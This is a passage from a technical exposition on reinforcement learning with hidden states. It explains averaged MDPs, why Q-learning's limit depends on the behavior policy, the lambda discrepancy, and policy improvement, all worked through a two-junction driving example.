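The averaged MDP gives the same result. In it, a visit to X leads to another visit with probability 3/5 × 2/3 = 2/5, however many times X has already been visited. A trip in the averaged MDP can therefore pass any number of junctions, while a real trip passes at most two. But the expected number of visits, 1/(1 − 2/5) = 5/3, and the average reward per visit, 4/5, are the same as on the real road, so the expected total reward is 5/3 × 4/5 = 4/3.

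The same argument applies beyond the road example to any episodic problem with γ = 1. The averaged MDP takes its transition probabilities from the policy's own visits, so it reproduces the expected number of visits to every observation. It also reproduces the average reward per visit. The one-step value at the start of an episode, averaged over the possible first observations, therefore equals the true return of the policy that produced the data.

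Full returns rate continuing and exiting equally, but one-step backups rate continuing lower. Suppose the driver is made to continue at one of the 1,500 visits, chosen at random, and follows the policy afterwards. In 900 cases the driver is at s1 and moves on to s2, where the policy earns 2. In the other 600 the driver is at s2 and gets 1. The average is (1,800 + 600)/1,500 = 1.6, the same as for exiting. The one-step learner instead credits each of the 900 cases with 4/3, its value for X, and gets (1,200 + 600)/1,500 = 1.2. Its estimate is lower because 4/3 is the expected return at s1, while a driver who has just continued and sees X again is always at s2.

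EXIT has no such error, so it looks better by 0.4. At p = 2/3 the slope of the true return is zero, so a small change in p would barely change the return. This is consistent with the equal full-return entries. A learner that shifted its policy toward the action with the higher one-step entry would exit more often and move away from the best memoryless policy.

### The value of entering an observation

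When γ is 1, visits that lead straight back to the same observation drop out of the count, so the one-step value of an observation is an average per entry into it. Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026) prove in *Commit to the Bit* that if the learner always enters an observation with the same distribution over its hidden states, wherever it came from, then the one-step value equals the true value averaged over that distribution. This condition must hold for every observation in the problem. The driver always enters X at s1, so V is the true value of s1.

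The fork at Y, with one branch to s1 and one to s2, breaks the condition. Suppose the driver takes each branch half the time and p is still 2/3. Full returns give the two branches their true values, 4/3 and 2. One-step backups give X the average over entries, 5/3, and give both branches the same value because both lead to X with no reward on the way. Sutton's example has the same structure.

Eberhard and colleagues argue that the visit-weighted average is the wrong value for an observation, and they do not conclude from such cases that full returns are the better choice. They give a good example, a corridor of k states that look alike. Each step into or along the corridor gives a reward of −1, and stepping out at the far end gives a reward of k. For a learner that always goes right, the values of the states therefore rise from 1 at the entrance to k at the exit. The episode starts just outside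 the entrance, in a state that looks different, where turning left ends the episode with a reward of 1. Going right earns −1 + 1 = 0 in total, so left is better.

With k = 9, the full-return value of the corridor is the average of 1 to 9, which is 5. A learner that looks one step ahead from the start would expect −1 + 5 = 4 from going right, and would choose wrongly. The one-step value is 1, the value of the corridor's first state, and leads to the right choice. (Minimizing the squared one-step error separately for each hidden state would give yet another value, 9.)

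The example is a convincing argument against looking ahead with full-return values. It is less convincing against a learner that stores full-return action values, because that learner's entry for going right at the start is the average of the returns it actually received after doing so, which is 0. The mistake comes from combining full-return values with a one-step look-ahead, which needs the value of a state on entry rather than an average over all visits.

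The gap between the two kinds of value depends on how much information the shuffle in the averaged MDP destroys. In the control problem that Gözel solves, the hidden quantity adds back, in the long run, exactly the motion that the controller removes from the observed quantity. Deviations therefore seem to persist almost as they would in a random walk to a learner that sees only the observed quantity, and a large deviation seems likely to be followed by high costs for a long time. At the best memoryless policy, the learner's one-step estimate of the cost's curvature (how sharply future cost rises as the deviation grows) is 16.7, while the correct average over hidden states is 1.11.

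### Using the gap to detect aliasing

In a fully observed process the two methods agree, so a gap between them is evidence of hidden states. A learner can measure this gap without knowing what the hidden states are or how many there are. Allen and colleagues define the lambda discrepancy as a weighted norm of the difference between action values computed with two settings of λ, such as 0 and 1. The norm can be, for instance, the root mean square over the observations and actions that occur under the policy. At p = 2/3 the driver's gap is 0 for EXIT and 0.4 for CONTINUE. CONTINUE makes up two thirds of the choices, so the discrepancy is √(2/3 × 0.4²), or about 0.33.

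For general p, the gap for CONTINUE is (1 − p)(4 − 3p)/(1 + p), which approaches zero as p approaches 1. A driver who always continues gets 1 on every trip, and both methods give CONTINUE a value of 1, so nothing in this driver's data shows that X covers two junctions. Allen and colleagues prove that, for a given problem and two given settings of λ, the discrepancy is either zero under every memoryless policy or nonzero under all of them except a set of measure zero. The driver's problem is of the second kind. A driver who occasionally exits has a nonzero gap, but it may be too small to detect in practice. At p = 0.99 it is about 0.005, which the noise in a modest number of trips would hide.

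The discrepancy can also be zero under every policy even though observations hide states. In some of these problems, the hiding is harmless because the hidden states occur in the same proportions regardless of history, which makes the problem equivalent to an MDP. One example is the coin toss that set the payoff at s2 for a driver who could tell the junctions apart.

Allen and colleagues also construct a case, called Parity Check, in which full returns and one-step backups agree even though hidden state hurts the learner. The learner sees red or blue, then pink or cyan, and then a white junction where it must go up or down. Up is right after red and pink or after blue and cyan, and down is right after the other two pairs. All four pairs are equally likely. Knowing only one color doesn't help the learner choose, so the expected return is zero at every observation and the two methods give the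 same values. A learner that remembered both colors could choose correctly every time.

To remedy this, they add one bit of memory with a randomly chosen update rule, which almost always produces a gap. In a true MDP, the extra bit would change nothing. They consider problems like Parity Check rare, because slightly altering the probabilities or rewards also brings the gap back. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) tests whether past observations improve predictions of the next one, without using values. In eight of 16 settings, however, the score fell as the hidden disturbance grew more persistent.

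The discrepancy can also help a learner find what to remember. If the driver ties a knot after the first junction and treats "X with a knot" as a separate observation, both methods give the same four values. Allen and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from step to step, to produce two value estimates at different settings of λ, and penalized the squared difference between them. They tested this on Battleship, a version of PacMan with short-range sensors, and two sizes of RockSample, in which an agent checks rocks with a noisy sensor and should collect only the good ones.

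In all four tasks, networks trained with the penalty learned faster and had better final scores than the same kind of network without it. On the larger RockSample, agents without the penalty learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved on that. Networks with two value estimates but no penalty never performed best in the search over settings, so the extra estimate alone probably doesn't explain the gain. The theorems don't fully explain it either, since they concern values that have converged, while the penalty acts on estimates that are still changing.

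Higher scores do not prove that a network has recovered the hidden state. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that on many standard control tasks, recurrent agents with part of the state hidden outperformed memoryless agents that could see all of it. Missing information therefore could not explain the memoryless agents' lower scores. Tao and colleagues then assembled tasks in which extra state information does raise scores, including Battleship and both sizes of RockSample. They tested three kinds of agent with memory on these tasks: a recurrent network, a recurrent network with the discrepancy penalty, and a transformer. All three did better than agents that saw only the current observation and worse than agents given more of the state.

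## What Q-learning converges to under a fixed behavior policy

A one-step learner that follows the policy it is evaluating converges to the values of an averaged MDP. Q-learning's target takes a maximum over actions, so its table instead describes a policy that may never have gathered any data. This is harmless in a fully observed MDP. When observations hide states, the table still converges, but to the optimal values of a fictional process whose rewards and transitions depend on the behavior policy.

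### The optimal values of the averaged MDP

Fix a behavior policy that chooses actions from the current observation alone, and let w(s | x) be its occupancy weights. In symbols, the rewards and transitions of the averaged MDP are

R̄(x, a) = Σₛ w(s | x) R(s, a)

P̄(x′ | x, a) = Σₛ w(s | x) P(x′ | s, a)

Like any MDP, it has optimal action values, which solve

Q(x, a) = R̄(x, a) + γ Σₓ′ P̄(x′ | x, a) max_a′ Q(x′, a′)

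Q-learning provably converges to this solution with probability one. The theorem assumes finitely many hidden states, observations and actions, a fixed behavior policy that tries every action at every observation it meets, a hidden process that settles into long-run frequencies, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace.

For the driver, let b be the behavior policy's chance of CONTINUE. The weights are 1/(1 + b) on s1 and b/(1 + b) on s2. EXIT at X ends the fictional trip with an average payoff of 4b/(1 + b). CONTINUE has an average reward of b/(1 + b) and leads back to X with probability 1/(1 + b). The entries therefore satisfy

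Q(EXIT) = 4b/(1 + b)

Q(CONTINUE) = [b + max(Q(EXIT), Q(CONTINUE))]/(1 + b)

If CONTINUE has the higher entry, the second equation gives Q(CONTINUE) = 1. This is consistent only if Q(EXIT) = 4b/(1 + b) is below 1, so b must be below 1/3. For b above 1/3, EXIT has the higher entry, and substituting its value into the second equation gives Q(CONTINUE) = b(5 + b)/(1 + b)². At b = 1/3, both entries are 1.

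| b | Entry for EXIT | Entry for CONTINUE | Greedy action | Greedy policy's true return | Behavior policy's true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.8 | 1 | CONTINUE | 1 | 0.81 |
| 1/2 | 4/3 | 11/9 | EXIT | 0 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 1.6 | 1.36 | EXIT | 0 | 4/3 |
| 9/10 | 1.89 | 1.47 | EXIT | 0 | 1.17 |

The greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest entry, earns nothing in three of the four rows. One of those rows is b = 2/3, the best memoryless policy, so even data from that policy lead Q-learning to the worst one. The driver who continues a quarter of the time earns the least while learning but ends up with the best deterministic memoryless policy.

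### Why the table converges

The proof in Sinha and colleagues compares each target with the solution Q\*. Let V\*(x) be the highest entry of Q\* at x, and V(x) the highest entry in the learner's current table. When the learner takes action a at x, gets reward r and sees x′, the target differs from Q\*(x, a) by the sum of three terms:

- reward noise, r − R̄(x, a)
- transition noise, γ V\*(x′) − γ Σ_y P̄(y | x, a) V\*(y)
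- value error, γ V(x′) − γ V\*(x′)

Each update moves the entry a fraction of the way to its target, so one can also split the table's total error into three parts, each with its own source.

In a fully observed MDP, the two noise terms have mean zero at every visit, but with hidden states they average to zero only over the long run, like the offsets that Chandak and colleagues isolate. The definitions of R̄ and P̄ guarantee this long-run average for every observation and action. Both terms are fixed functions of a Markov chain consisting of the hidden state, the observation and the action, so by a law of large numbers for such chains, their contributions to the error go to zero.

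The value error contains the learner's own entries, so averaging alone can't remove it. But it is at most γ times the largest error in the table, because a row's maximum can't be off by more than the row's worst entry. Once the noise parts are small, each update pulls the remaining error toward a strictly smaller value, so the error keeps shrinking until it is comparable to the noise parts, which also go to zero.

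This argument needs γ below 1. The driver's γ is 1, but CONTINUE leads back to X only a fraction 1/(1 + b) of the time, and this fraction plays the role of γ. At b = 1/4 it is 0.8. If both entries start at 0 and each round replaces them with their average targets, the entry for CONTINUE goes to 0.2, 0.84, 0.872, 0.898 and so on toward 1. From 0.84 onward, the remaining gap shrinks by a fifth each round. At very small b the fraction is close to 1 and the entry barely moves, because almost none of the data include the end of a trip past both junctions.

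### Which policies and learning rates the theorem covers

In 1994, Singh and colleagues proved that Q-learning converges to the solution of the equation above under any fixed stationary policy that gives every action a positive probability, provided that the hidden process is ergodic and the learning rates never increase. This includes policies that depend on the observation, because the paper defines a policy as a rule that assigns action probabilities to each observation, and the theorem does not exclude such rules. Thirty years later, Sinha and colleagues describe the theorem too narrowly, as assuming that the actions are independent draws from one distribution that ignores the observation.

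Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, report the condition on the policy correctly. They add that the 1994 paper doesn't study whether the limit corresponds to some MDP. The 1994 paper's commentary doesn't address this, but its equation directly gives the rewards and transitions of such an MDP.

Kara and Yüksel extend the result from single observations to finite windows. Their learner has a table row for each combination of the last k + 1 observations and the last k actions, and the hidden states may form a continuum. The averaged process assigns hidden states the probabilities that a Bayesian would compute by assuming that the hidden state k steps ago came from the long-run distribution under the behavior policy, then updating only on the contents of the window. With k = 0, the window contains only the current observation, and the probabilities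 are the occupancy weights.

The 2024 theorem covers any summary of the past that the learner can update step by step, such as a recurrent network's state, if that state can take only finitely many values. It also covers policies that repeat with a fixed period, where the learner keeps a separate table for each phase of the period. Chandak and colleagues derive the same equation without assuming an underlying Markov process, as long as the stream of observations and actions is stationary and ergodic.

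*Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (Kara, Saldi and Yüksel, 2021) applies the idea to a learner that observes the full state but groups similar states into bins. For example, a robot arm's angle varies continuously, but a table can hold values for only a finite number of bins. The bin acts as the observation and the exact angle as the hidden state. Q-learning on the bins again converges to the optimal values of an averaged model. The resulting policy approaches the best possible one as the bins get finer, provided that transitions vary continuously with the state. States in a small bin behave almost alike, so it hardly matters how the average weights them. This reasoning doesn't apply to the driver, whose two junctions call for opposite actions.

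Kara and Yüksel also require the learning rate at the nth update of an entry to be about 1/n, which makes the entry a plain average. They warn that the usual textbook conditions, that the rates have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, don't determine the limit. In their example, a process alternates between two states and the learning rate is zero at every second step, so the learner learns from only one of the two states.

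Sinha and colleagues return to the textbook conditions but allow the learning rate to depend on past observations and actions. Their wording is too permissive because a program can meet both sum conditions while setting the rate to zero on every visit to X after the driver's first in each trip. Its entry for EXIT then tends to 0, the first-visit value, instead of 4b/(1 + b). Requiring the rate to depend only on how often the entry has changed, and never to increase, avoids this problem.

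### The best return in a fictional process

Q-learning thus implicitly maximizes return in the averaged MDP. This return equals the true return for the behavior policy, but the two can differ for other policies. The earlier argument from visit counts can be turned into a short proof of the equality, which also shows why it can fail for other policies.

Take an episodic problem with γ = 1, and let π be the behavior policy. Let m(s, x) be the expected number of steps per episode at which the hidden state is s and the observation is x, and let m(x) be the sum of these over s. By definition, m(s, x) = w(s | x) m(x). Every visit to an observation x′ either starts the episode, with probability ρ(x′), or follows some earlier step. Hence

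m(x′) = ρ(x′) + Σ m(s, x) π(a | x) P(x′ | s, a)

where the sum runs over s, x and a. Replacing m(s, x) by w(s | x) m(x) and summing over s gives

m(x′) = ρ(x′) + Σ m(x) π(a | x) P̄(x′ | x, a)

where the sum now runs over x and a. This is the equation for the expected visits of π in the averaged MDP. It has only one solution, because any route by which a real episode can end is also possible in the averaged MDP, so fictional episodes end too. The real and the fictional visit counts are therefore equal. The same substitution works for the rewards:

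J(π) = Σ m(s, x) π(a | x) R(s, a) = Σ m(x) π(a | x) R̄(x, a)

The left-hand sum is the true return of π and the right-hand sum is its return in the averaged MDP.

For a continuing task, long-run frequencies replace the expected visits, and the term for starting drops out. The equation then implies that the real frequencies of the observations are also the stationary frequencies of the averaged MDP, so the average reward per step is the same in both. If γ is below 1, the returns from the start generally no longer match, because the weights count early and late visits equally while the return discounts later rewards.

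The proof breaks down for any other policy. Its visits have their own shares of hidden states, but the averaged MDP keeps the shares from the behavior policy. For the driver one can compute the size of the error. A policy that continues with probability p has a return in the averaged MDP of

b(4 − 3p)/(1 + b − p)

while its true return is p(4 − 3p). The two are equal at p = b, as they must be, and also at p = 1, because a driver who never exits ends up with 1 on the real road and on the fictional one. For p between b and 1 the prediction is too low, and for p below b it is too high. The worst case is p = 0. With data from b = 1/2, the averaged MDP predicts 4/3 for a driver who always exits, because a third of all visits to X in the data were visits to s2. A driver who always exits never gets there.

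The slope of the predicted return in p has the same sign as 1 − 3b at every p, so the policy that maximizes the predicted return is always p = 0 or p = 1, never p = 2/3. This is typical, because an averaged MDP is still an MDP and therefore always has a deterministic optimal policy, even where the best memoryless policy must be stochastic.

The best fictional return is also never lower than the behavior policy's true return, because the maximum includes the behavior policy and the averaged MDP values that policy correctly. Q-learning's table therefore always predicts that switching to the greedy policy will do no harm. At b = 1/2, the driver earns 1.25 per trip under the behavior policy and the table predicts 4/3 after the switch, but the driver then gets 0. In a fully observed MDP, the switch would be guaranteed not to lower the return.

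### Three behavior policies, three results

Sinha and colleagues tested the theorem on a problem with two actions, six hidden states and two observations, each covering three of the states. Some transitions give a reward of 1, others 0.5 and the rest nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. They ran ordinary Q-learning 25 times under each of three fixed behavior policies, compared the learned Q-tables with the limits computed from the averaged MDP, and calculated the true return of each greedy policy. With two actions and two observations, there are only four deterministic memoryless policies, the best of which earns 2.633.

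| Chance of action 0 at the two observations | True return of the greedy policy |
|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.064 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 2.633 |

The runs ended close to the computed limits, so neither bad luck nor a shortage of data explains the differences. One behavior policy led to the best result available, and its mirror image led to a policy that never collects any reward. Choosing actions uniformly at random led to about 40% of the best return. This problem and the driver's both confirm a conjecture that Singh and colleagues made in a footnote, that Q-learning would not, in general, find the best deterministic memoryless policy.

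Adding a clock raised the best achievable return, but the learned policy still depended on the behavior policy. With separate tables for odd and even steps, the best deterministic policy earns 6.793. One behavior policy that alternated between two sets of probabilities led to this return, while another led to only 0.532. Uniform exploration gave 1.064, the same as without a clock, because a behavior policy that ignores the clock makes the weights the same in both phases, so the two tables converge to the same values. Sinha and colleagues leave open how to recognize a good behavior policy in advance. For the driver, any b below 1/3 works, but finding that threshold requires knowing the payoffs.

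### Softening the maximum

Many practical learners modify the maximum in Q-learning's target so that the learned policy stays random. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, extend the theorem to these learners. A regularizer is a penalty on the action probabilities. Entropy regularization penalizes policies for being predictable, and KL regularization penalizes them for departing from a reference policy. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ.) With an entropy penalty of strength 1/β, the value of the next observation changes from the highest entry to

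(1/β) ln Σ_a exp(β Q(x′, a))

and the learned policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β Q(x, a)). As β grows, both approach their ordinary Q-learning counterparts. The table converges to the optimal values of the averaged MDP with the same penalty added. The averaging itself doesn't change, so neither does the dependence on the behavior policy.

For the driver with b = 1/2 and β = 1, the entry for EXIT is still 4/3, but the entry for CONTINUE rises from 1.22 to 1.90. The learned policy continues with probability 0.64 and earns 1.33, almost the maximum for a memoryless driver, whereas ordinary Q-learning earns 0 from the same data.

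This is mostly luck. The entropy term works like a bonus for every random choice, and continuing at X often leads to another choice and another bonus. If β is close to 0, the bonus outweighs the payoffs, and the policy continues with probability 0.68, which happens to be near 2/3, whatever the payoffs are. With a weaker entropy term, at β = 10, the driver continues with probability 0.29 for a return of 0.91, and the return falls to 0 as β grows further. A KL penalty toward a fair coin gives no such bonus, and at β = 1 it leads to p = 0.46 and a return of 1.20. The ability to learn a random policy does carry over to other problems. Sinha and colleagues count this as a big advantage because random memoryless policies can beat deterministic ones.

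The test of the extended theorem with an entropy penalty used a problem with four hidden states and two observations, with 25 runs of 100,000 steps each. The entries again settled at the computed limits. The test is easier than it looks because one of the two cases of aliasing is temporary. States 0 and 3 share an observation, and half of all runs begin in state 3, but under the published transition probabilities no other state leads to state 3. Once the process leaves it, it never returns, so its long-run weight is zero. The only lasting aliasing is at the other observation, where about 66% of visits are to state 1 and 34% to state 2. The match confirms the theorem but doesn't show whether the learned policy is good, and the paper states that convergence to the best policy of its kind is not guaranteed.

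### How much the learned policy can lose

General bounds limit the damage in terms of how badly the averaged MDP misdescribes the real process. Suppose someone knows the complete history h of observations and actions, while the learner knows only x. Let ε be the largest possible difference between the expected reward given h and a and the averaged reward R̄(x, a). Let δ be the largest possible distance between the true distribution of the next observation given h and a and the averaged one, measured in total variation, which is the largest difference in probability that the two assign to any event. For a stationary learner, the bound in Sinha and colleagues then becomes

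loss ≤ 2[ε + γ δ (max V − min V)]/(1 − γ)

where V(x) is the highest entry at x and the loss is relative to the best policy with full memory. The bracket is the most that one step of averaging can distort a value. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up the distortion over all later steps. The factor of 2 is there because averaging can make the best policy look worse than it is and the greedy policy look better.

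This bound is useless for the driver. At b = 1/2, exiting at s2 gives a reward of 4 while the averaged reward is 4/3, so ε is 8/3. With γ = 0.9, the bound is more than 53, although no return can exceed 4. A bound on action values from Chandak and colleagues has a similar problem. If the distribution of the next observation given the learner's summary is within ε of its distribution given the complete history, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learned values are within ε/(1 − γ)² of the best full-memory values. At γ = 0.9 that is 100ε, while no value can exceed 10. Such bounds are more useful for judging what happens as the summary improves than for assessing any one table.

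Kara and Yüksel make this precise for windows. The fictional Bayesian described above starts from a wrong belief about the hidden state k steps ago, then sees the same observations and actions as a Bayesian with perfect memory. If their beliefs end up close, the averaged MDP is nearly right. In control theory, the procedure that updates the belief is called a filter, and filter stability means that beliefs from different starting points converge as the same data arrive. The loss is then at most a constant times the remaining distance between the two beliefs after k steps.

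The simplest reason for beliefs to converge is that the starting state has less and less effect on later states. In one of Kara and Yüksel's examples, a machine is either working or broken and gives a noisy signal about its condition. If nobody repairs it, a broken machine is broken at the next step with probability 0.9, and a working one with probability 0.4. If one observer is certain that the machine is broken and another is certain that it works, then one step later, before any signal arrives, they assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to its being broken. The gap between their probabilities has halved from 1 to 0.5, and it halves again at the next step.

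The signals complicate matters, because conditioning on the same signal can push two beliefs apart. Kara and Yüksel use a theorem that combines both effects in one factor:

α = (1 − overlap of transitions) × (2 − overlap of signals)

The overlap of two distributions is the probability they share, and one takes the smallest overlap over all pairs of hidden states and, for transitions, over all actions. If α is below 1, the loss is at most 4C αᵏ/(1 − γ)², where C is the largest cost of a single step. The bound covers only costs incurred once the window is full. It also requires the behavior policy to visit every hidden state with positive long-run frequency, because Bayesian updating can never raise a prior probability of zero.

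In the machine example the transitions overlap by 0.5 and the signals by 0.6, so α = (1 − 0.5) × (2 − 0.6) = 0.7. With γ = 0.8 and a cost of at most 4 per step, the bound on the loss is 400 × 0.7ᵏ. No policy's total discounted cost can exceed 20, so the bound is uninformative until k = 9, when the table already has 524,288 rows. Guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires k = 17 and about 34 billion rows. Kara and Yüksel note that the number of samples needed also grows exponentially with the window length.

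In practice, much shorter windows can be enough. The formula is especially conservative for informative signals. A signal that reveals the machine's condition perfectly would make every belief correct immediately, but its overlap of 0 doubles α. In two of the three numerical examples, the loss fell as the window grew even though α was above 1.

Longer windows don't always help. Sinha and colleagues describe a T-shaped maze in which a sign at the start shows whether the goal will be up or down at the far end of a corridor with 2n identical cells. The goal never moves, so the sign's information stays relevant, but no later observation repeats it. A learner has an average return of 0, the same as guessing, until its window is long enough to cover the whole corridor and include the sign.

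With a clock of period three, a policy can solve the maze for any n without a window. It waits one step before setting off after one of the two signs, so the clock's phase at the junction depends on which sign it saw, and it uses the phase to choose between up and down. Q-learning may not find this policy, because its table again depends on the behavior policy.

### When the behavior policy changes

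Most people who use Q-learning choose actions with an ε-greedy policy, which usually takes the action with the highest entry and otherwise takes a random one. When the action with the highest entry changes, so does the behavior policy. This changes the weights, and with them the values toward which the entries are moving. The proof needs the long-run distribution of a single policy, and Sinha and colleagues say it doesn't cover ε-greedy Q-learning or Sarsa.

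If the behavior policy changes for a while and then stays fixed, the theorem applies from that point on. The table at that moment becomes the new initial table, which doesn't affect the limit as long as the remaining learning rates have an infinite sum. The difficult case is a policy that keeps changing as the table changes.

The driver's problem shows that such a learner may have nothing to converge to. Suppose the driver takes a random action 10% of the time. While CONTINUE has the higher entry, b is 0.95, and the entries move toward 1.95 for EXIT and 1.49 for CONTINUE, which would put EXIT ahead. Once EXIT is ahead, b is 0.05, and the entries move toward 0.19 for EXIT and 1 for CONTINUE, which would put CONTINUE ahead again. If the driver waits for the table to converge before each change of policy, the two policies alternate forever, with a true return of 1.09 when CONTINUE is ahead and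 0.19 when EXIT is. The policies alternate in this way at any rate of random actions below two thirds.

If the driver instead updates the policy after every trip, with very small learning rates, the two entries should drift to a tie. Setting their average movement to zero gives both a value of 1, with CONTINUE slightly ahead on about 90% of trips and EXIT on the rest, so the table never settles on a ranking of the two actions. The average return is also 1, which is less than the 4/3 available to a memoryless driver but more than the 0 that a fixed b of 1/2 leads to.

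## Why averages under the learner's own policy track the true return

Changing the policy changes the occupancy weights, so the values a learner uses to choose a new policy are out of date as soon as it adopts that policy. This kept the ε-greedy driver switching back and forth. Jaakkola and colleagues proved that a learner can still improve steadily if it uses full returns and changes its policy only a little at a time. For small changes, the shift in the weights matters much less than the shift in the actions.

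### The policy improvement theorem

The theorem covers average reward per step in a task that never ends, but the argument is shorter for episodes with γ = 1. Suppose each hidden state s always produces the same observation x, as the junctions do. If the sensor is noisy, we can count its reading as part of the hidden state. Let π be the old policy, π′ the new one, and V(s) the expected return from s under π.

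Run the new policy for one episode, and at every step write down

r + V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward and s′ is the next hidden state. In the sum over the episode, all the V terms cancel except the first, because the s′ of one step is the s of the next and V is zero after the end. What remains is the return minus the old value of the starting state. On average that is J(π′) − J(π), the gain from switching.

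The expected value of r + V(s′) after action a in state s is Q(s, a). If m′(s) is the expected number of visits to s under the new policy, the gain is therefore

J(π′) − J(π) = Σₛ m′(s) Σₐ π′(a | x) [Q(s, a) − V(s)]

This formula is exact for policy changes of any size. The bracketed term is the advantage of a in s, or how much better it is to take a there than to follow the old policy. The learner can't use the formula directly, because it depends on hidden states and on how often a policy the learner hasn't tried yet would visit them.

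Now make the change small. Let the new policy follow the old one with probability 1 − ε and some other memoryless policy μ with probability ε. In each hidden state, the advantages average to zero under the old policy, because V(s) is that policy's average of Q(s, a). Only the part from μ is left:

J(π′) − J(π) = ε Σₛ m′(s) Σₐ μ(a | x) [Q(s, a) − V(s)]

The sum already has a factor of ε. The new visit counts m′(s), which weight its terms, differ from the old counts m(s) by at most a constant times ε, so replacing m′ with m changes the result by at most a constant times ε².

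With the old visit counts in place, one can group the hidden states by observation. Each m(s) is the number of visits to x times the occupancy weight w(s | x), and averaging the state-level values with these weights gives the full-return entries. Hence

J(π′) − J(π) = ε Σₓ m(x) Σₐ μ(a | x) [Q_full(x, a) − V_full(x)] + O(ε²)

where V_full(x) is the policy's average of the entries at x, and O(ε²) stands for a remainder of at most a constant times ε². For a continuing task, long-run frequencies replace the visit counts, and the left side is the change in average reward.

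The learner can measure everything in the first-order term. It can also pick the best action at each observation separately, because any interaction between changes at different observations is part of the remainder. The batch algorithm of Jaakkola and colleagues does this by estimating the full-return entries under the current policy, moving a small amount of probability toward the action with the highest entry at each observation, and repeating. It stops when no action at any observation has an entry above the policy's average.

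### Small steps on the road

For the driver, one can see the second-order term directly. Let the probability of CONTINUE change from p to p′. At s1 this moves a probability of p′ − p from EXIT, worth 0, to CONTINUE, worth 4 − 3p. At s2 it moves the same probability from a payoff of 4 to a payoff of 1, but only on the trips that get there, which are now a share p′ of the total. So

J(p′) − J(p) = (p′ − p)(4 − 3p) − 3p′(p′ − p)

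Replacing p′ with the old share p in the last term gives the first-order estimate (p′ − p)(4 − 6p). The true gain is exactly this estimate minus 3(p′ − p)². Raising p from 0.5 to 0.51 gives an estimated gain of 0.01 and a true gain of 0.0097. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 gives an estimated gain of 0.1 and a true gain of 0.07.

The full-return entries are 4p/(1 + p) for EXIT and (4 − 2p)/(1 + p) for CONTINUE. There are 1 + p visits to X per trip, so the theorem gives

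dJ/dp = (1 + p)[Q(X, CONTINUE) − Q(X, EXIT)] = 4 − 6p

which is the slope of the true return. Each entry describes what happens if the driver deviates at one visit and then goes back to the old policy, whereas a change in p affects both junctions. The two agree to first order because, with a small change, a trip hardly ever has two altered choices. The effects of single deviations therefore simply add up over the 1 + p visits.

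| p | EXIT, either method | CONTINUE, full return | CONTINUE, one-step | Slope of true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1.33 | 2 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| near 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

A driver who takes small steps toward the action with the higher full-return entry raises p when it is below 2/3 and lowers it when it is above. The driver therefore reaches the best memoryless policy from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. If each step moves p a tenth of the way toward always taking the better action, p eventually stays between 0.6 and 0.7, where the driver earns at least 1.32 of the possible 1.33. Smaller steps bring the return closer to the maximum.

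Small steps on Sarsa's one-step entries instead lead the driver to p = 1/3. The difference between the entries for CONTINUE and EXIT is p(1 − 3p)/(1 + p), which is positive below p = 1/3 and negative above it. At p = 1/3 the driver earns 1 per trip, which is a quarter less than the best memoryless policy earns and no more than a driver who always continues. Both entries equal 1 there, so the driver stops adjusting p, although the true return is still rising with a slope of 2.

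### The part of the slope that one-step values leave out

The theorem doesn't help Sarsa's driver, even though the driver follows the policy it evaluates and has the right occupancy weights. The theorem requires full-return entries, and the one-step entries are those of the averaged MDP. They give the correct slope of the return in the averaged MDP, but in that MDP the weights are fixed properties of the road.

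Let F(p, b) be the return that the averaged MDP predicts for a driver who continues with probability p, when the weights come from a driver who continues with probability b. The two arguments coincide for a driver who follows the policy that produced the data, so J(p) = F(p, p). The slope of the true return therefore has two parts:

- from changing the choices while the weights stay fixed: p(1 − 3p)
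- from the effect of those choices on the weights: (1 − p)(4 − 3p)

The two parts add up to 4 − 6p. Sarsa's entries contain only the part with fixed weights. At p = 1/3, that part is 0 and the omitted part is 2.

The shift in the weights therefore has a first-order effect in the averaged MDP but only a second-order effect in the theorem. The full-return entry for CONTINUE already includes the effect of the driver moving from s1 to s2 rather than to an average junction. Once the entries account for where each action leads, the only remaining error comes from counting visits at the old rates. One-step entries replace the value of s2 with the stored value of X, so they don't reflect that continuing makes the next exit worth more.

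### What goes wrong with large steps

A greedy update switches entirely to the action with the highest entry, which corresponds to ε = 1. The second-order term is then as important as the rest. Near p = 0, the full-return entries are 4 for CONTINUE and 0 for EXIT, so a greedy driver switches to always continuing. Near p = 1 they are 1 and 2, so the driver switches back. The policies alternate forever, earning 1 and 0 in turn, even though every entry is an accurate average of real returns. (The driver must explore a little to get these values.)

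The theorem's first-order term predicts a gain of 2 for the switch from p = 1 to p = 0, but the second-order term is −3, so the driver loses 1. In the exact formula, exiting is worse than always continuing by 1 at s1 and better by 3 at s2. A driver who always continues visits both junctions on every trip, so the entries weight them equally and exiting looks better. After the switch, the driver exits at s1, which loses 1, and never reaches s2, where exiting would gain 3.

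This can't happen in a fully observed MDP. There the greedy action has an advantage of at least zero in every state, so the exact formula can't give a loss, whatever the new visit counts are. With merged states, the learner can ensure only that the average advantage at each observation, computed with the old policy's weights, is at least zero.

Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, give an example of a worse outcome than alternation, in which greedy updates always end at the worst policy. The learner starts in state A and chooses once, going left through B and D or right through C and E. It stores one shared value for B and E, and another for C and D.

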